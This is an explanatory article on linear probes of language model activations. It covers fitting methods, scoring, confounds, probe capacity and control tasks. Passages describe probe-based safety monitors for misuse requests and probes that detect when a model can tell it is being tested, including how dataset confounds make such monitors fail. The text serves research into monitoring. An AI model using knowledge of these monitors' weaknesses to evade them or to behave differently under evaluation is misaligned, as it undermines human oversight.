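# Linear probes on language model representations: what they can and cannot separate

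## What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property of a neural network's input from the network's internal numbers. For a language model, that property, or *feature*, might be the sentiment of a film review, the part of speech of a word, or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. If the probe predicts the feature well on texts outside its training set, then a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers can recover information about the feature. The probe's score alone does not support the stronger conclusions that people often want to draw.

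Neuroscientists were already using linear classifiers on brain scans to decode what information the brain represents at a given moment. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes this practice as the inspiration for linear probes. In language processing, *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the approach to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The classifiers came to be called "probes" through *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers. It compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block measured, with almost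 no increases along the way.

A linear probe measures how easily a weighted sum of a layer's activations can extract some information, rather than how much of that information the layer contains. Alain and Bengio used this distinction to explain why probes can become more accurate in deeper layers, even though a layer cannot add information about the image that the layer before it lacked. The raw pixels of a photograph already determine whether it shows a lion, but a weighted sum of pixels will not detect the lion. The network gradually rearranges the information until a weighted sum of a layer's activations can detect it.

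Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to build a large catalogue of what models' internals contain, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). This kind of research continues. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, for example, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes for 12 features at 19 points in the training of two small models to see when each feature became readable.

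More recently, developers have used probes for monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on its public Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes add little expense because the model already computes the internal numbers they read. The best probes in the paper, which were more elaborate than linear ones, performed about as well as a second language model reading the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the price. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports a saving of about a million-fold for its own monitors. Anthropic has built a similar system for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that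 in both companies' designs, a probe checks requests first and passes some on to a language model.

### Activations and how to collect them

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to every token's vector, computed partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector for the last word of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an *activation*.

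The length of an activation vector, usually written $d$, depends on the model. Meta's smallest Llama 2 model uses 4,096 and its largest uses 8,192, while DeepSeek-V3, a much bigger open model, uses 7,168. Developers of the leading closed models do not publish this number. Llama 2's largest model has 80 layers, so a sentence of 20 tokens produces 1,600 activations of 8,192 numbers each, and an experimenter has to choose which ones to probe.

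Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) followed the usual procedure in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran the names of places, people and works through Llama 2 models and saved the activation on the last token of each name at every layer. With $n$ names, this gives one table per layer, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. They paired each table with a column of known answers, such as dates, or two columns for latitude and longitude. They then trained only the probe on this data, leaving the language model's weights frozen.

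Some features belong to a whole text rather than to any one token. The simplest linear probe in the work of Kramár and colleagues handles these by scoring every token and averaging the scores: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w\cdot x_j$, where $x_j$ is the activation on token $j$, $n$ is now the number of tokens, and $w$ is the vector of the probe's learned weights.

### Three ways to fit a probe

**Logistic regression** suits yes-or-no features. Given an activation $x$, the probe outputs a probability

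$$p = \sigma(w\cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

and training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if example $i$ has the feature and 0 if it does not. The sum punishes confident mistakes. The last term, the regularisation, punishes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. The direction $w$ is the *probe vector*. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, treat a logistic regression on one layer's activations as the baseline that any cleverer monitor has to beat. Details vary between groups. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, first rescales the activations to mean zero and unit variance and then sets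 $\lambda = 10$.

For features that are quantities, such as a date or a latitude, the standard choice is **ridge regression**. Stack the activations into the table $A$ and the answers into $Y$. The weights then have an exact formula:

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2 = (A^{\top}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}Y.$$

Experimenters normally pick $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They hold back part of the training set, fit a probe on the rest with each candidate value, and keep the value whose probe best predicts the held-back part. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tries twenty values between 0.01 and 1,000 this way.

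The **difference of class means** is the average activation of the examples with the feature minus the average activation of those without it, $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, so it needs no optimisation. The score of a new activation $x$ is $\theta\cdot x$. This simple method does surprisingly well. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), it separates a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones with an AUROC (explained below) between 0.72 and 0.91. It can even be the better choice when labels are scarce, since a few dozen examples give a more reliable estimate of two averages than of a boundary in thousands of dimensions.

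### Scores

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly. This score is simple to understand but easy to misread. If 2% of requests are attacks, a probe that labels every request "no attack" is 98% accurate.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the feature scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the mix of classes. However, AUROC does not measure performance at a particular alarm threshold, which the operator of a deployed monitor has to choose.

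For quantities the usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

which compares the probe's squared errors with those of a lazy rival that always predicts the average $\bar y$. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the rival, and negative values are worse. When *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for the locations of places within New York City on the smallest Llama 2 model, it obtained 0.218, against 0.219 in the original. In other words, the probe leaves 78% of the variation unexplained.

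All three scores mean little unless they come from examples that the probe did not see in training.

### Reading one feature by cancelling another

The probe vector for a feature can differ from the vector the model uses to represent that feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows this with a two-dimensional example that has two features, "cat" and "happy".

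Suppose activations have only two entries. When a text is about a cat, the activation moves by $(1,0)$. When the text is happy, it moves by $(1,1)$. These are the features' *representation vectors*. If $z$ stands for a feature's value, 0 or 1, the activation is

$$x = z_{\text{cat}}(1,0) + z_{\text{happy}}(1,1).$$

In a *linear representation*, the activation is a weighted sum of this kind, with one vector per feature. The two vectors are 45 degrees apart, so they overlap. We can compare two candidate probes for "cat", the vector $(1,-1)$ and cat's own representation vector $(1,0)$.

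| Text | Activation | Reading with (1, −1) | Reading with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| cat only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| happy only | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| both | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |

The vector $(1,-1)$ recovers "cat" exactly because it is at right angles to *happy's* representation vector. Happiness adds one to both entries, and subtracting one entry from the other cancels it. Cat's own direction does worse because it gives the same score to a cat text that isn't happy and a happy text that isn't about cats. If all four kinds of text are equally common, its AUROC is 0.875 and no threshold classifies more than three quarters of them correctly.

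The general rule follows from one line of algebra. If feature $j$ has representation vector $a_j$, a probe vector $b_i$ for feature $i$ returns

$$b_i\cdot x = \sum_j z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j).$$

A clean reading requires $b_i\cdot a_i = 1$ and $b_i\cdot a_j = 0$ for every other $j$. The representation vectors need not be orthogonal to each other, and $b_i$ need not point along $a_i$. Garg and colleagues construct sets of features in which $b_i$ and $a_i$ are almost at right angles, but this requires long vectors. If all the vectors have length one and the readings are exact, each probe vector must equal its representation vector.

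Which of the two directions training finds depends on the method. When the four kinds of text are equally common, happiness averages out, so the difference of class means is $(1.5, 0.5) - (0.5, 0.5) = (1,0)$, cat's representation vector. Logistic regression with light regularisation approaches the direction of $(1,-1)$, because that direction separates the classes with the widest margin. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe this as a weakness of logistic regression when the goal is to find the feature's own direction. For classification, they correct the difference of means $\theta$ to $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class. In the cat example, with a little noise added so that the inverse exists, this correction rotates $(1,0)$ to the direction of $(1,-1)$.

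*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem in brain research. In its example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so its weights are $(1,-1)$. Both weights are equally large, even though the second sensor records no brain signal, and a surgeon who took large weights to mark the relevant tissue might cut in the wrong place. The paper's remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance of the data, which turns them back into a pattern of activity. Applied to the cat probe, this recovers the direction $(1,0)$.

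Because of this difference, a probe vector that reads a feature perfectly can be a poor choice for changing that feature in the model. Since $(1,-1) = 2\,(1,0) - (1,1)$, adding the "cat" probe vector to an activation raises "cat" by two but also lowers "happy" by one.

### Four claims that rest on the same score

Writers use a good probe score to argue that a feature can be decoded, that the model represents it linearly, that the probe has isolated it from other features, or that the model uses it. Some of these claims can be true when others are false.

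A held-out score most directly measures **decoding**, provided the probe has not memorised its answers, which researchers check with control tasks that assign labels at random. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a decoding claim is definite only when it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. One of its examples is a model trained on records of Othello games. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The first probes targeted the wrong feature, so their low scores were little evidence about whether the model tracked the board. Decoding is nearly all that matters for a misuse monitor, as long as it remains accurate on real traffic.

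**Linear representation** is a claim about how activations are built, and a probe can succeed even when that claim is false. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, including models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. A straight line can separate any one day from the others, so seven probes, one for each day, could all score perfectly although no single direction runs from Monday to Sunday. A probe can also fail when the representation is linear. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation from *linear accessibility*, the stronger condition that a linear probe can recover each feature's value, and the two are no longer equivalent once a model stores more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

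**Isolation** fails most easily, because the training data may not separate the target feature from others that occur with it. Suppose that every cat text in the training set is happy and every other text is not. The only activations are then $(0,0)$ and $(2,1)$. The vectors $(1,-1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ all separate them perfectly, but $(0,1)$ reads happiness and ignores cats. Milder versions of this occur in real results. *How High Is 0.6?* found that the spelling of place names accounts for half to two-thirds of the raw $R^2$ of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for the locations of places in the world and in the United States. The probes did recover 63 to 77% of what spelling left unexplained, so the geographical finding still holds, but the raw $R^2$ also includes what spelling alone can predict.

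**Use** refers to what the rest of the network does with the activation, which an ordinary probe does not measure. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of the method and cites experiments by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who deleted the directions that linear probes had found for features such as part of speech and then measured how well the model still predicted words. Removing features that probes could read very well did not always harm the predictions much.

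## Building the dataset: confounds that a probe can use instead

As the cat example showed, a probe can seem to detect cats when it actually detects happiness, if only the cat texts in its training set are happy. Researchers often create this problem by accident when they take the examples for each label from a different source. The groups of texts then differ in length, layout, vocabulary and topic as well as in the intended property. Any of these differences is a possible *confound*, and a probe can score highly by using just one.

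### Why a probe uses whatever differs between classes

The first step in training a logistic regression already shows the problem. Suppose the weights start at zero and the probe gives every example the same probability $q$, the share of examples that have the feature. With $n$ examples, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$-\sum_i (y_i-q)\,x_i = -n\,q(1-q)\,(\mu^+-\mu^-).$$

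Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the first step points along the difference of class means. In a linear representation, that difference is

$$\mu^+-\mu^-=\sum_j(\bar z_j^{+}-\bar z_j^{-})\,a_j,$$

where $\bar z_j^{+}$ and $\bar z_j^{-}$ are the average values of feature $j$ in the two classes. Every feature whose average differs contributes its representation vector, whether or not the researcher had it in mind. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for erasing information from activations, proves a general result: under logistic regression's loss, no linear probe can improve on a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean activation.

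Suppose half of the texts are about cats, and 90% of the cat texts are happy but 10% of the others are. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the difference of means is now $(1,0)+0.8\,(1,1)=(1.8,\,0.8)$, which mixes the two features. Further training can correct this if the activations are noiseless, because the direction $(1,-1)$ still recovers the cat feature exactly. With noisy activations and a penalty on large weights, the probe usually keeps some of the confound because doing so lowers the loss. Even if the model did not represent cats at all, a probe could reach 90% accuracy by detecting happiness.

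### One benchmark for each kind of reasoning

Logicians distinguish deduction, which draws conclusions that must follow from the premises, from induction, which generalises from cases, and abduction, which looks for the best explanation. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined whether probes can show that a language model represents the three differently. They used 250 logic problems from the LogiQA 2.0 benchmark for deduction, 250 science questions from ARC-Challenge for induction and, for abduction, 250 questions from αNLI, which asks for the hypothesis that best explains two observations. They gave all 750 questions to Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, and recorded the activation on the last token of each prompt.

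A logistic regression predicted the kind of reasoning at close to chance in the early layers and with 100% cross-validated accuracy at layer 32. The three groups of activations barely overlapped. Many researchers would take this as strong evidence that the model represents each kind of reasoning separately.

Sahoo and colleagues argue that the separation comes entirely from the format of the questions. For their main test, they described each question by its source benchmark, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They used ridge regression to predict the activations from these descriptions, subtracted the predictions, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was about 33.5% accurate, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

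However, the regression would have produced this drop whatever the model represented. Every deductive question comes from LogiQA, and every LogiQA question is labeled "deductive", so the source column is identical to the label column. An ordinary regression that includes this column leaves residuals that average zero within each class. All three classes then have the same mean, and by the theorem in *LEACE* no linear probe can beat a constant guess on those data. (Ridge regression shrinks its estimates slightly, so the cancellation here is nearly exact.) *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about privacy audits that erase an attribute from image data and then probe for it. In these audits, chance accuracy on the data used for the erasure "holds by construction".

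Even if Qwen3-14B represented reasoning type perfectly, the regression would have removed that representation too. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that including the source may remove genuine signal, and they leave a regression on only option count and response length to future work. Their experiment shows that this design cannot separate reasoning type from source. The 100% score is therefore not evidence for reasoning representations, though they may still exist.

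Their smaller checks do not settle this either. A probe for the source also reached 100%, but its labels were the first probe's labels under different names, so the two results had to match. When they kept only the two benchmarks with four answer options, accuracy stayed near-perfect, so option count is not the only difference that a probe can use. The reported accuracy for option count alone, 33.3%, looks like a mistake. αNLI questions have two options and the others have four, so a classifier that labels every two-option question "abductive" and every four-option question "deductive" would get 500 of the 750 right, or 66.7%. One would expect 33.3% if the option count had been the same in every row.

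Sahoo and colleagues also looked for differences in how the model reasons. They wrote a description of each kind of reasoning, compared the model's written solutions with the descriptions using last-layer activations, and assigned each solution to the closest one. The assignments matched the benchmark's label 42.5% of the time. They take this to mean that the model reasons in largely the same way throughout, since it answered 86% of the questions correctly without clearly changing its approach. But with 750 solutions, 42.5% is about five standard errors above chance, so the solutions do differ somewhat, though perhaps only in subject matter. The modest agreement could also reflect a crude measure, since they report no check of the method on solutions of a known type.

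Finally, they tried *steering*, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model writes. They took the difference between two classes' mean activations at layer 32 and added it while the model retried questions it had got wrong. The model then answered 40.0% of them correctly, against an average of 31.7% with 20 random directions of equal length. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the targeted one, which gives $p=(5+1)/(20+1)=0.286$. The test used at most 15 questions, so the gap between 40.0% and 31.7% is little more than one question, and an experiment of this size would miss most real effects. The steering vector would still be confounded in a larger experiment, because the difference between two benchmarks' means includes everything that distinguishes the benchmarks.

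### Nine collections of learners' essays

The effect of a confound is easier to measure when source and label overlap only partly. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict how well the writer of an essay knows a foreign language. The labels were levels on the Common European Framework of Reference, from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced). They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, activations from seven models, and five kinds of probe, including linear probes and small neural networks.

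They tested the probes in two ways. First they held back a fifth of the essays from the pooled data. Then they left out one whole collection at a time, trained on the other eight and tested on the missing one. Their score was quadratic weighted kappa,

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays at level $i$ that the probe places at level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if predictions and true levels were unrelated. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and an error of two levels costs four times as much as an error of one. For comparison, the researchers trained a baseline on only three numbers: essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

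| | Held-back essays | Unseen collection |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Three-number baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Advantage of the probes | 0.141 | 0.043 |

On essays from unseen collections, the probes lost about 35% of their score and about 70% of their advantage over the baseline. This may be because the collections cover different ranges of proficiency. All but two of the 806 Italian essays are at level B1 or below, while all but one of the 488 essays in ICLE500, a collection of English essays by French speakers, are at B1 or above. A probe that recognises Italian can therefore rule out the upper levels without measuring the writer's skill, but this helps only when the test essays come from the same collections.

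Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that probing is not a reliable way to find a measure of proficiency that works across languages. Part of the drop may instead come from differences in how the collections define proficiency. One uses the level of the course that the student attended, another averages the scores of three raters, and ICLE500 converts rankings by recruited judges. Even a perfect measure of skill would lose some agreement between them. Scores on unseen collections also varied widely around the average. Linear regression on E5-Large scored 0.520 at its best layer, well above the baseline, while on Qwen3-8B it averaged 0.248 across layers, well below the baseline.

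### Choosing labels that vary within a source

Before collecting any activations, a researcher can tabulate the labels against every easily measured property, such as source, length, format and author. An empty cell is a combination missing from the data. Six of the nine cells are empty in a table of reasoning type against source for Sahoo and colleagues' data. One remedy is to label individual examples instead of whole datasets. Sahoo and colleagues suggest this for future work, for instance by probing for subtypes of reasoning within LogiQA.

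Adding a few examples can sometimes remove a shortcut. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) used probes to predict the colour of one node, "node A", from diagram-reading models' activations for one small image patch at a time. On patches that contained coloured nodes, the probes reached 100% by using the patch's colour, without detecting whether the node was node A. The researchers then added diagrams that had no node A and labelled them "N/A", so the patch's colour alone no longer gave the right answer.

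### Matched pairs

Another approach is to write examples in pairs that differ only in the intended property. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts to find a direction for whether a model is being tested or used normally. The prompts in each pair contain the same task and match in style, length and topic, but one is worded as a user's request and the other as part of a test.

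Suppose the activations for pair $i$ are $x_i^+=c_i+t+u^+$ and $x_i^-=c_i+u^-$, where $c_i$ stands for the task, $t$ for the intended property and $u^\pm$ for the particular words that signal it. The difference is

$$x_i^+-x_i^-=t+(u^+-u^-).$$

The task cancels but the wording does not, and if every pair uses the same wording, adding more tasks cannot average it away.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a probe's direction depends on the wording of the prompt. He wrote six ways to present a prompt as a test and six to present it as ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put identical tasks inside each. With the wording fixed, directions from two separate halves of the tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of wordings had an average similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68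 degrees. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between the probe's score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording. Noël estimates that researchers need about nine wordings to rank models reliably, on the generous assumption that the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

Researchers who cannot write their own pairs sometimes select matching examples from existing data, but discarding the rest can distort the result. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of matching men and women on strength, which removes many of the strongest and weakest people and so narrows the range the classifier trains on. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found that such selection also raises accuracy artificially, because it tends to remove the examples hardest to classify.

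### Crossed designs

A crossed design includes every combination of the intended property and the confound. If the combinations are equally common, the confound averages out of the difference of means, as happiness did in the original cat example.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) applied this to probes that distinguish tests from ordinary use. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and casual user messages, so the format correlates with the label. Devbunova added the two missing combinations: user messages that another model had rewritten in benchmark format, and casual lines of dialogue from the MuTual benchmark. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified as a test.

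| Training data | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Ordinary use, casual format | Ordinary use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two usual combinations | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four combinations | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognise the benchmark format. The second mostly ignored format, but it may have learned to recognise the source of the prompts instead. Both sets of ordinary prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, while all the test prompts come from benchmarks. The MuTual result supports this suspicion. Devbunova kept only the first line of each dialogue, which contains little to suggest a test, yet the probe classified every one as a test. Crossing removes only the confounds that the researcher includes, and each additional yes-or-no confound doubles the number of combinations to fill.

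### Holding out a whole source

If each label has several sources, a researcher can train a probe on all but one and test it on the one left out, as in the essay study. Fomin (2026) did this in *When Benchmarks Lie* for probes that detect malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996, while leaving out whole datasets gave 0.912. The gap on three other models was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

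Eleven of the datasets each contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could get the label right by recognising the dataset. A linear classifier identified the dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. The problem also affected a dataset that was half malicious and half harmless, where the probe's accuracy was 94.5% when it had trained on other prompts from that dataset and 69.1% when it had not.

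Testing a probe on a held-out source can reveal that it relies on a confound, but doesn't remove that reliance. The test can also miss a confound that the held-out source shares with the training sources. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found that question-answering datasets differed greatly in how well they revealed a model's shortcuts. If the held-out source contains only one class, AUROC can't be calculated for that source alone. Researchers then have to pool scores from probes trained on different data, as Fomin did, or report accuracy at a fixed threshold.

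### Regressing out a measured confound

When the data already exist and the researcher has measured the confound, regression can remove the confound's linear effect on the activations. The researcher predicts each activation from the confound and trains the probe on the residuals. For a yes-or-no confound, this means subtracting each group's mean activation from the activations in that group.

The cost depends on how strongly confound and label go together. In the cat example with 90% and 10% happy texts, the happy group's mean is $(1.9,1)$ and the other group's is $(0.1,0)$. After subtraction, the second entry is always zero and the first is

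- 0.1 for a happy cat text and 0.9 for an unhappy one;
- −0.9 for a happy text about something else and −0.1 for an unhappy one.

Before the regression, the average cat text differed from the average other text by $(1.8,0.8)$, of which "cat" itself contributed $(1,0)$. The difference is now $(0.36,0)$, so happiness no longer contributes to it, but only 36% of the contribution from "cat" is left. In general, the regression multiplies the label's own contribution by $1-r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between label and confound, here 0.8. At $r=1$, as with Sahoo and colleagues' benchmarks, none of that contribution remains. The confound is also still present, since a low value among cat texts now indicates happiness.

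He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If the label and confound are associated at all, no transformation can remove all linear information about the confound, both overall and within each class, while keeping any about the label. In their chest X-ray example, 88% of patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of patients without a tube. They recommend removing the confound only within each class. In the cat example, this deletes the direction $(1,1)$, the representation vector for happiness, and leaves "cat" intact. The method needs data for all four combinations, so it could not fix a design with empty cells.

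Confounds can be harder to separate in real activations. Fomin deleted the 16 directions that best identified the datasets of prompts, and the probe's performance on held-out datasets worsened by an average of 1.75 percentage points. Deleting random directions made almost no difference, which suggests that the probe needed some of the same directions to detect malicious prompts.

The regression must also be fitted on only the training data. If a researcher subtracts group means calculated from all the data, each group's residuals sum to zero over the whole dataset. In five-fold cross-validation, a group's mean in the training part is then minus one quarter of its mean in the test part. A probe that learns from these small leftover differences will tend to make wrong predictions on the test part, where they have the opposite sign. Snoek and colleagues found accuracy significantly below chance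 for this kind of reason, and showed that fitting the regression separately in each fold removed the bias. *Family lexicon*, a brain-imaging study, used the corrected procedure to control for the length of names familiar to each participant.

Regression can also make a confound easier for a nonlinear classifier to find. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) deliberately regressed out the label itself, as Sahoo and colleagues' regression in effect did. On data about bank customers, a decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. It was still 0.98 after the researchers shuffled every input, which removed any real information about the label. Subtracting slightly different means from two groups leaves each with its own set of values, and a tree can identify the group from tiny differences between them. Repeating the analysis on shuffled inputs is a useful check, since any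 score above chance must come from the procedure.

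## Choosing the probe's capacity

Even with a well-built dataset, a high score may come more from the probe than from the activations. A linear probe can fit a very large number of different labellings when the activations have thousands of dimensions, although researchers often choose linear probes because they expect them to be too weak to learn much by themselves.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

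Suppose we have $n$ activations with $d$ entries each and give every activation one of two labels. There are $2^n$ ways to do this. A result from the 1960s, Cover's function-counting theorem, gives the number of labellings that a linear boundary through the origin can separate perfectly:

$$C(n,d)=2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i}.$$

The theorem assumes that the activations are in *general position*, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. (A probe with an offset $b$ has one extra dimension.)

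Orhan (2014) gives a short proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. The proof adds one new activation to $n$ old ones. Every separable labelling of the old ones extends to the new one in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating boundary passes exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so there are $C(n,d-1)$ such labellings. So $C(n+1,d)=C(n,d)+C(n,d-1)$, and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

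When $n\le d$, the sum contains every binomial coefficient and $C(n,d)=2^n$, so the probe can fit every labelling. Sahoo and colleagues' study of reasoning types met this condition, with 750 examples and activations with 5,120 entries. If those activations are in general position, a linear probe can separate them perfectly into any two groups, including groups chosen by coin flips. This also follows without the theorem, because a perfect fit only requires weights that satisfy 750 equations $w\cdot x_i=y_i$ in 5,120 unknowns.

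Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence of anything here, and a moderately larger dataset would not change that. With 10,000 examples in 5,120 dimensions, the probe could fit about 99% of all labellings. That share falls to exactly half at 10,240 examples and about 0.6% at 10,500. Because the drop is so abrupt, Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, proposed two random examples per weight, or $2d$ examples in $d$ dimensions, as the natural capacity of a linear classifier.

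Cover also asked when the training examples determine the label of a new one. He called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both classify every training example correctly can put it in different classes. With 750 examples in 5,120 dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. Under random labellings, his formula implies that about one new point in nine is still ambiguous with ten training examples per dimension.

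Probes often do well on new texts anyway, for two reasons that Cover deliberately left out of his analysis. Examples with the same label tend to cluster, and training algorithms tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap between classes. A held-out score measures whether this happened in a particular case. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026), for example, a probe trained on 320 examples at a time in 1,024 dimensions could have fitted any labels. When Nabi shuffled the labels, its held-out accuracy was 48.75%, about what guessing would give.

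### What regularisation, rank and sample size change

A penalty on large weights makes some labellings more expensive to fit than others. Suppose the activations have length $r$ and are roughly at right angles to each other. To output $+1$ or $-1$ as required on $n$ randomly labelled examples, the probe has to combine a piece of every example:

$$w=\frac{1}{r^2}\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad \lVert w\rVert^2\approx\frac{n}{r^2}.$$

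Now suppose instead that the label moves every activation by $+m$ or $-m$ along one shared direction. A weight vector of squared length $1/m^2$ along that direction gives the same outputs, however many examples there are. If $m^2$ is 1% of an activation's squared length $r^2$, then $1/m^2=100/r^2$. With 750 examples, fitting the random labels takes 7.5 times as much squared weight as reading the real feature. A suitable penalty on squared weight can therefore suppress memorisation and leave the feature readable, though it also makes any real feature that moves the activations only slightly harder to read.

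Regularisation also changes the probe's direction. With a very large $\lambda$, a logistic regression's direction stays close to that of its first training step, which is the difference of class means. A smaller $\lambda$ lets it move towards the direction with the widest margin between the classes.

The value of $\lambda$ is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports how the activations were scaled. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, prove that one-to-one linear maps with a shift leave their measure of linear separability unchanged, but such maps can change the result of a penalised probe. If every activation doubles in length, the probe can make the same predictions with weights half as large, so the same $\lambda$ constrains it less.

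When a feature has several labels, limiting the probe's *rank* reduces its capacity. With $K$ labels and $d$ dimensions, the weights form a $K \times d$ matrix, and a rank limit of $\ell$ forces the probe to make all its decisions from $\ell$ directions. For 45 labels and 1,024 dimensions, a limit of 10 reduces the number of free weights from 46,080 to 10,690. The limit has no effect on a yes-or-no probe, which already has rank one.

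By Cover's count, a smaller training set is easier to fit perfectly, but it also gives the probe fewer individual words or names to memorise. If these recur in the test set, having memorised them can raise the held-out score. Control tasks can detect this kind of memorisation.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a singular noun, a past-tense verb and so on. A probe could do well by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb. Testing on held-out sentences does not prevent this, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences.

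They measured the probe's ability to memorise in four steps:

1. For every distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags drawn more often.
2. Relabel the whole corpus, training and test parts alike, so that each word always has its random tag, whatever the context.
3. Train a probe of the same form, with the same settings, on the same activations to predict the random tags.
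4. Subtract its test accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*.

The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can only learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (small neural networks with one or more hidden layers) on activations from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The table shows their results for linear probes and perceptrons with one hidden layer. *Dropout* means randomly switching off some of the probe's inputs or hidden units during training.

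| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default settings | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, 40% dropout | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Perceptron, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Perceptron, 40% dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
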